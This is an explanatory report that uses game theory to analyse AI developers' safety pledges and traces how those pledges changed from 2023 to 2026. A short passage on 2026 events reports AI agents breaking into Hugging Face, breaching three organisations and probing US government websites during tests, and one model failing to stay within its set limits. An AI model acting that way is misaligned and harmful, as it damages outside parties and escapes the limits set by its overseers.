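# Doubt, Reputation and Signalling in AI Developers' Safety Pledges

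## What does it mean for one AI developer to doubt another's safety pledge?

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise about how it will handle systems that may be dangerous. The developer might promise to test them before release, hold them back until safeguards are ready, or pause their development. It writes the pledge itself and can revise it. Several leading companies have published such pledges since 2023. These companies compete, so how much one loses by keeping its pledge depends on what the others do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point to an obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

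Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to pause work on any model that crosses a danger threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Both have models close to that threshold, and neither can see inside the other's laboratories. A loses little by pausing if B pauses too, but if B carries on, A gives up its place in the market and B's model creates the danger anyway. So each has to guess what the other will do when deciding whether to pause.

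### Two games that look alike

Game theorists call this situation a game. It has players (the two developers), actions (pause or race) and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff measures how much the player values the outcome, including profit, safety and everything else it cares about. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In an equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only its own action. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* divides this definition into two conditions, that each player acts optimally given its beliefs about the others and that those beliefs are correct. Doubt about a safety pledge affects a developer's beliefs about what the other will do.

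In the table below, which shows a prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that, for this argument, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. A would race even if it were certain that B would pause, so in a single play of this game, doubt about B does not affect A's choice.

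The game becomes an assurance game if the payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. That payoff might fall because the lone racer would bear the blame for an accident.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to pause if B pauses, and still does best to race if B races. There are two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they pause. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone. Suppose A has no idea what B will choose and treats pausing and racing as equally likely. Pausing is then worth 2 to A on average and racing 2.5, so A races, even though it would prefer that both pause and has no particular reason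 to think badly of B. A's trust threshold is the lowest probability of B pausing at which A does best to pause.

Researchers differ on which payoff table fits AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps, compared with 1.0 for a safe one, and earns more in that round whatever the rival does. But unsafe choices also build up risk that can later wipe out everything the company has earned, so the choice that is better in every round may still be a poor plan for the whole race.

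In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's willingness to stop depends on how large the risk is relative to the profit from further scaling. When the risk is low, the firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The paper begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken at face value, these answers express the preferences of an assurance game. They are weak evidence, though, because an executive whose firm faced a prisoner's dilemma would lose nothing by saying the same.

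### How a belief falls

In the assurance game, A needs to estimate what B will do, and game theorists usually build that estimate from types. A player's type is its set of private characteristics, here mainly how willing it is to keep a pledge when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A committed type keeps its pledge whatever it could gain by breaking it. A conditional type prefers to keep its pledge if it expects its rival to do the same, and a racing type develops at full speed regardless. B knows its own type, but A has only a prior belief, which is the probability it gives to each type before it sees what B does next.

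A can use Bayes' rule to revise that belief. Suppose, for simplicity, that B can only be committed or racing, and that A starts out 80% confident that B is committed. B then releases a model without the safety report it had promised to publish alongside it. A committed developer might do this in 20% of cases, because testing overran, and a racing one in 60%. A multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a committed B and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a racing B. The probability that B is committed is now 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%.

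That fall from 80% to 57% is enough to make A switch from pausing to racing, even though B may have been committed all along. With the payoffs of the assurance game, pausing is worth 3.2 to A and racing 2.8 when A's confidence is 80%. At 57%, pausing is worth about 2.3 and racing about 2.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would have raced both before and after the late report. A's confidence also recovers more slowly than it fell, at least with these numbers. If B publishes its next report on time, A's confidence rises only to 73%.

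### Pledges and credible commitments

None of this would trouble A if it could rely on B's promise. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as an act by which an actor binds itself, so that going back on its word would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. If a developer can later rewrite its pledge, the pledge may be neither binding nor credible.

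Making the pledges binding would change the payoffs in the tables. A penalty of 2 on any developer that races while its rival keeps its pledge would turn the prisoner's dilemma into exactly the assurance game above. Cooperation would become possible, but it would depend on trust. A penalty of 3 on racing in all circumstances would make pausing the best response to anything the rival does, in either game, so A would no longer need to judge B's character.

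A pledge does much less to remove doubt if breaking it carries no penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why one player should expect another to carry out an announced intention if there is some benefit in ignoring it. The problem is milder in the assurance game, but a developer that means to race still gets 3 rather than 2 if its promise persuades the other to pause. Sincere and insincere developers therefore have the same reason to publish the same pledge. A mid-2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on voluntary commitments says that, in the long run, nobody should expect them to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

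Pledges also differ in what they depend on. The primer covers if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if its model has a given dangerous capability, it will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place. The promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, and a developer that keeps it while others race gets the worst payoff in either table.

A conditional pledge, to pause if rivals pause, guards against that outcome but leaves open who goes first. If each developer imitates the other, both follow the rule whether they pause or race. With an escape clause, a developer pauses by default but may drop its pledge if, in the primer's example, an actor outside the pledge comes close to building more capable models. The difference matters most when A knows little about B. A conditional pledge gives A no reason to pause until it has some sign that B will, whereas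 a pledge with an escape clause holds A to the pause until it has some sign that B is pulling ahead. However, A normally judges that sign for itself, and B may be unable to tell an honest use of the clause from an excuse.

### Four things to doubt

When developer A doubts that developer B will pause, the doubt may be about B's intentions, capabilities, view of the danger, or beliefs about A. Evidence that resolves one of these doubts may not resolve the others.

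Doubting a rival's intentions means being unsure what type of actor it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this very simply for rival states. One state is randomly either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. The other state cannot tell whether its rival would want to use a decisive advantage from powerful AI against it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops, whatever happens.

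Even if B means well, its AI may be more advanced than A thinks. In one variant of Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes abandoning a joint slowdown more tempting. A may also doubt B's competence. Hammond and colleagues point out that an actor may be untrustworthy because of its incentives or because it lacks the competence to do what it promised, and dangerous-capability tests are easy to get wrong. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model that seems harmless in testing may behave differently with other prompts or better tools. B could therefore cross its own threshold without noticing.

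Developers can disagree about the danger without bad faith or incompetence. If B sincerely thinks the risk is small, then by the reasoning of *Racing to Ruin*, B may have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma while A has those of the assurance game. B then races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, and both end up with a payoff of 2. Here A's accurate knowledge of B causes the harm, and reassurance about B's honesty would not help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence, leaves out such differences in belief. It only conjectures that unequal beliefs about the cost of unaligned superintelligence, and how much each side can learn about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational. It also leaves uncertainty about the capability gap to later work.

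Finally, A may be unsure what B believes about A. If B is a conditional type, it pauses only if it expects A to pause, so even if A is quite sure of B's type, it still has to consider whether B expects it to pause. If two conditional developers each believe the other is a racer, both will race, and each will then see the other racing, which seems to confirm its mistaken belief.

### Three routes to unravelling

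Unravelling is a chain of withdrawals in which each withdrawal, or the expectation of one, gives the next developer a reason to withdraw. It can start from expectations alone, from developers knowing when the game will end, or from a breach that others observe.

In an assurance game, doubt alone can be enough to end a pause, and more easily as the number of players grows. Suppose five developers have pledged to pause, one racer is enough to spoil the pause for everyone, and each developer thinks every other one is 90% likely to keep its pledge, independently of the rest. Each then sees only a 66% chance that all four of its rivals will keep their pledges, which is just too low to make pausing worthwhile with the payoffs used above. If one developer hints that it may withdraw, and the other four now think it only 50% likely to keep its pledge, the chance that each of those four sees drops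 to 36%, even though nobody has broken a pledge.

A known last round can lead both developers to race even if neither doubts the other. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma ten times and know that there will be ten rounds. Both race in the tenth because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since both will race in the tenth regardless, they gain nothing by cooperating in the ninth, so they race there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it depends on demanding assumptions. People who play long games of fixed length mostly cooperate until the last few rounds. Doubt about whether a rival is as calculating as it seems can sustain cooperation. In work by Kreps and colleagues from 1982, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both players may cooperate until close to the end if a player sees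 some chance that its rival follows tit for tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

An uncertain ending also blocks the backward induction argument. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of stopping after each one, so no company ever knows that it is in the last round. Real developers do not know when their last round will come either, if that round is the arrival of a system so capable that later retaliation would be pointless. But they may not need a date, because the induction can start once they can identify a stage after which the threat of future punishment no longer outweighs the immediate gain from defecting. The argument also depends on the payoffs. In an assurance game, it is an equilibrium for both players to pause even in the final round, so the induction lacks its first step. In *Racing to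 Ruin*, backward reasoning favours restraint. Past a certain level of risk, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either firm can stop first and count on the other to follow, as long as each sees the other's decision immediately.

The third route begins with an observed breach. When the game repeats with no known end, a developer can answer a rival's defection by racing in later rounds, and this threat can make it worthwhile to keep a pledge that a developer would break if the game were played only once. The threat is useful only as long as it deters defection. If one side does defect, tit for tat allows a return to mutual cooperation once that side resumes cooperating, whereas a rule that never forgives does not. Much also depends on the monitoring lag, which is how long a rival's breach goes undetected, and on how clearly others can tell a breach from an accident. The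 missing safety report was enough to make A race. If B is a conditional type whose tests had overrun, it now sees A racing despite a pledge and has its own reason to stop pausing.

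## What has happened to AI developers' safety pledges since 2023?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first joint pledge by real AI companies, a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test new models for dangerous capabilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, to label AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models could and could not do, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change. Unlike the promises to pause in the examples above, these commitments did not require a company to delay or stop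 anything, so a company could keep all eight without falling far behind a rival that ignored them.

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

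The average company met just over half of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but it does not match the individual scores they report.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

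A company scored zero in this study when the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a commitment, so a zero does not prove a broken promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose what they did, and a company with good security has reasons to keep the details secret. High scores can also mislead, since several companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed any company's behaviour. Almost 18 months after the first signatures, a rival that relied on public information often could not have told whether a company was quietly keeping its word or doing nothing.

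### The first promises to pause

Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's version made if-then commitments tied to a series of increasingly strict AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not get them ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" until its safeguards could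 keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

From the beginning, Anthropic's policy had a narrow escape clause under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. A competitor that was simply moving faster would not have met that description.

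Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would copy the policy and governments would eventually turn it into law. Other companies soon copied it. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and described it as one more way of meeting the commitments it had made that July. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

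A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds it had chosen itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had now all promised to stop under some conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. By then, however, companies had begun to change the promises in their frameworks.

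### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic widened its escape clause in the second version of its policy, released in October 2024. It said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. A rival no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe for the clause to apply.

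OpenAI added a similar clause to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by helping novices make known biological weapons, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing the model.

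To use the clause, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. These conditions make a false excuse harder, because others can check a public announcement. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the rival's safeguards, so the minimum could fall a long way if the rival had almost none. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after it appeared.

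OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also takes rivals into account. When it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. The three conditions above do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's release could influence OpenAI's standards without any public announcement. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

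In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects, made AI self-improvement a separate category, and dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. It retained a commitment to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That commitment does not mention competitors, but the clause on rivals covers Critical systems as well as High ones. OpenAI also said it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

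Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The September version added harmful manipulation, a risk close to the one OpenAI had removed five months earlier. Google DeepMind's researchers argue in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* that the company's security recommendations are effective only if the whole industry adopts them. They do not state what Google will do if others refuse, so this falls short of an escape clause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) added a lower set of capability levels, meant to reveal less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement and has little external accountability.

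A framework can therefore cover more risks and still bind the company less. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts welcomed Google's addition of new risks to its framework, but one reviewer noted that the company had effectively voided the promises to pause that earlier versions contained. Reviewers likewise praised Meta's analysis of how people might misuse its models, but found that the company had weakened its promise to pause and did not disclose its thresholds, and that its framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions.

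xAI's framework raises a different problem. According to the same index, it contains some useful thresholds, but no procedure connects the crossing of a threshold to a decision about deployment, and no one has clear authority to make that decision. A rival watching xAI could learn that a model had crossed a threshold and still not know whether the company had broken a promise.

### Anthropic's third version

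On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. The word "pause" does not appear in the company's announcement, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in a separate post that the biggest change was moving away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. The table lists the main differences, based on Williams and Freund's comparison.

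| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Anthropic adopts them, but may relax them if rivals lack equivalents | Anthropic adopts them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Commitment by Anthropic | Recommendation to the whole industry |
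| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic must make an affirmative case that the risks are acceptable | Recommendation that developers provide a "strong argument" about the risks |
| Safeguards already in use (ASL-3) | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |

The second row shows Anthropic moving from a pledge with an escape clause to something close to a conditional pledge. Its policy therefore no longer favours caution when it is unsure what its rivals are doing. If two companies followed the new rule and neither had a clear lead, neither would have to adopt the stronger safeguards first.

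Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. One was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A second reason was that the federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth and had little interest in safety rules. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

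Anthropic also cited competition. Williams and Freund report its view that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The company may also have had reasons it did not state.

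Anthropic promised to publish more to make up for what it had removed. It will issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The reports will explain how dangerous the models are overall and why the company decided to proceed. If that decision rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the risk others already create, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade itself on.

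Under version 3.0, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a comparable cost. A rival's good conduct can therefore add to Anthropic's obligations, whereas an ordinary escape clause gives a company a reason to find fault with its rivals. The cost condition still leaves Anthropic plenty of discretion.

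Anthropic also changed its list of risks, adding sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems and removing radiological and nuclear risks. It removed its references to hacking too, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. It did not explain the removals. Removing hacking soon looked awkward, because by July the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in nearly every major operating system and browser.

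Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they argue that it is better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would not carry out. Retaining the promise and then invoking the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to understate how much its models added to the risk. But they also point out that, while the promise lasted, releasing a dangerous model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that admits a high risk while justifying the release will have less effect. Many people had also believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

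Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because by its own account it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which the required safeguards might have proved impossible. It therefore never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking its word. A rival trying to work out what type of developer Anthropic is can observe only that it revised the pledge when keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. Either a committed developer with a badly designed pledge or one that had never intended to pause might have done the same.

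### How outside experts graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its index in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and five of the companies also answered its questionnaire. Seven experts in AI and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 points and a C 2.0.

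| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause. They saw the same flaw in every developer's framework, which was that a company need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors do not apply similar ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with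 the index, Russell went further and claimed that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does leave room for such a release, since Anthropic could find the risk unacceptably high in a Risk Report and still defend the decision to proceed, but this does not show that the company plans to do so.

The grades are a poor guide to how firm a promise is. Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous winter and still had the highest grade for its framework, although it had dropped its best-known commitment in between. The reviewers were rewarding its detailed thresholds, outside reviews and named officer responsible for the policy, all of which can improve even as a company drops a promise to pause. The institute's own views also affect the results. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling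 for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies had published, as Wang and colleagues did, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims.

One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own pledges. But OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, so Anthropic's decision to drop its promise cannot explain that clause. The wider escape clause in Anthropic's second version did come before OpenAI's, though the order alone does not show that one led to the other.

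### Pauses and new promises in 2026

The leading companies began to speak more favourably of a joint pause while they were weakening their own promises. In July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced models. The institute noted their many conditions, which required several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said what should trigger a pause or who should decide when to end it.

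On 14 July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, US-led organisation to test advanced models before release. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as based partly on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Testing could be voluntary at first and might later be required for releasing a model in the United States. A company that agreed to this would no longer be the only judge of whether it had kept its pledge, as it is under every framework described above.

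The first pauses that companies carried out that summer followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, METR reported in August. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

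OpenAI stopped work again in September, when the Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the report. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

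Neither company made these pauses conditional on the other's actions, so at least some developers will sometimes stop alone. But a company whose systems have just attacked outsiders has reasons to stop besides its pledges, including the risk of lawsuits and further damage. The summer pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's work. They are weak evidence about whether either company would stop for months while a competitor overtook it.

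On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a slowdown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, according to the news agency ANI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. Coordination between companies, the step that would hurt a company most if a rival defected, remained a proposal. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, the broadcaster ETV Bharat reported.

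On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. As in 2023, the promises are voluntary, and the government cannot enforce them in court. President Trump called them "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The accord adds an auditor to the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues had called this the key flaw in the commitments' design.

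## How can doubt alone end cooperation that both sides want?

Even with the promises made in 2026, a developer can't be certain what its rivals will do, so it has to act on a guess. In the assurance game above, a developer gets 4 if both keep their pledges, 2 if both drop them, 3 if only it drops its pledge and 0 if only it keeps its pledge. Let q be developer A's estimate of the probability that developer B keeps its pledge. Keeping is then worth 4q to A, and dropping is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Keeping is at least as good when 4q ≥ 2 + q, which gives A a trust threshold of q = 2/3. If A puts the probability at 60%, it drops its pledge, even though it wants both to keep their pledges and thinks B probably will.

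The threshold depends on two differences between payoffs. If B keeps its pledge, A gains 1 by keeping too (4 rather than 3). If B drops its pledge, A loses 2 by keeping (0 rather than 2). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1). If a lone keeper got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-half. But it would stay at two-thirds even if B's restraint became far more valuable to A. If A got an extra 10 whenever B kept its pledge, whatever A did, A would compare 14 with 13 instead of 4 with 3, so it would still gain only 1 by keeping.

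If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is a racing type, and otherwise expects B to keep its pledge, A is 90% confident that B will keep it. That is well above the threshold, so a doubt this small would have to grow to end cooperation.

### How a small doubt spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how doubt alone can end cooperation that both sides want. It models two states that choose simultaneously whether to build new weapons, but the same reasoning applies to two developers choosing whether to drop their pledges. The table gives the payoffs for one of the developers, A.

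| A's payoff | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0 | −d |
| **A drops** | μ − c | −c |

Here d is A's exposure, the amount it loses if it keeps its pledge while B drops its own. The gain μ (mu) is what A gets by moving ahead of B when B keeps its pledge. A's private cost of dropping its pledge is c, which might include losing staff and customers, and the leaders' own fear of causing an accident. Each developer knows its own c but not its rival's. It knows only how common each cost is among developers, and it cannot infer its rival's cost from its own.

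A developer with c below μ is a racing type, because it gains by dropping its pledge even if its rival is certain to keep its own. One with c between μ and d is a conditional type. Baliga and Sjöström assume that even the highest possible cost is below d, so their model contains no committed types. All types, including the racing ones, would rather both developers keep their pledges than both drop them.

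If A expects B to drop its pledge with probability p, A loses pd on average by keeping its own. If A drops its pledge, it loses c but expects to gain (1 − p)μ from getting ahead. So A drops its pledge if c is less than pd + (1 − p)μ.

In this example with invented numbers, c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, μ is 1, and d is 12. The 10% of developers with costs below 1 will drop whatever happens. A developer that expects this 10% to drop does best to drop if its own cost is below 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1, as it is for 21% of developers. But if 21% will drop, the cut-off rises to 3.31, and 33% will drop. The table shows the rest of this calculation and repeats it for a lower exposure of 6.

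| Step of reasoning | Share that drops, d = 12 | Share that drops, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 18% |
| 4 | 46% | 19% |
| 5 | 61% | 19% |
| 6 | 77% | 20% |
| 7 | 95% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 20% |

Each developer can work through all of these steps before anyone acts, so the pledges can collapse without a breach, a missed report or even a rumour. With an exposure of 12, a developer with a cost of 9 also drops its pledge. It is very unlike a racing type, since it would lose 8 by dropping its pledge if its rival kept its own. It drops the pledge only because it has concluded that its rival will almost certainly do the same.

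When exposure is 6, the cascade stops at 20%, because a developer that expects 20% of rivals to drop their pledges does best to drop its own only if its cost is below 2. This case falls outside Baliga and Sjöström's assumptions, since the 40% of developers with costs above 6 are committed types, which would keep their pledges even if they were sure that their rival would not. As exposure rises above 6, the share of developers that drop their pledges grows quickly, to half at an exposure of 9 and to all of them at 10.

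Baliga and Sjöström call the general test the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is below c, and let d be the exposure. The condition is that F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c. A developer that expects every type with a lower cost to drop would then lose at least as much by keeping as by dropping, even without counting any gain from getting ahead. If the condition holds, every type drops in the only equilibrium. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, F(c) is c/10, so the condition holds whenever the exposure is at least 10.

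The condition does not depend on the size of μ, so the result holds however rare the racing types are. If μ is reduced from 1 to 0.1 in the example with an exposure of 12, only 1% of developers are racing types, but everyone still drops, after 18 steps instead of eight. The wide spread of possible costs drives the cascade. At every point on the scale, some developers are only slightly more reluctant to drop than the ones already expected to, so each step adds the next group.

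If developers know each other's costs fairly well, there is no such chain. Suppose each is 99% sure the other's cost is close to 5. Even if the other is certain to drop in the remaining 1% of cases, the expected loss from keeping is only about 0.12, far too little to make a developer whose own cost is 5 drop its pledge. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that the distrust has to be mutual. In the example with an exposure of 12 and 10% racing types, suppose A's cost is publicly known to be 5. A can then keep its pledge, because it would drop only if its cost were below 2.1. B can see this, so B keeps too unless it is a racing type. Both dropping remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

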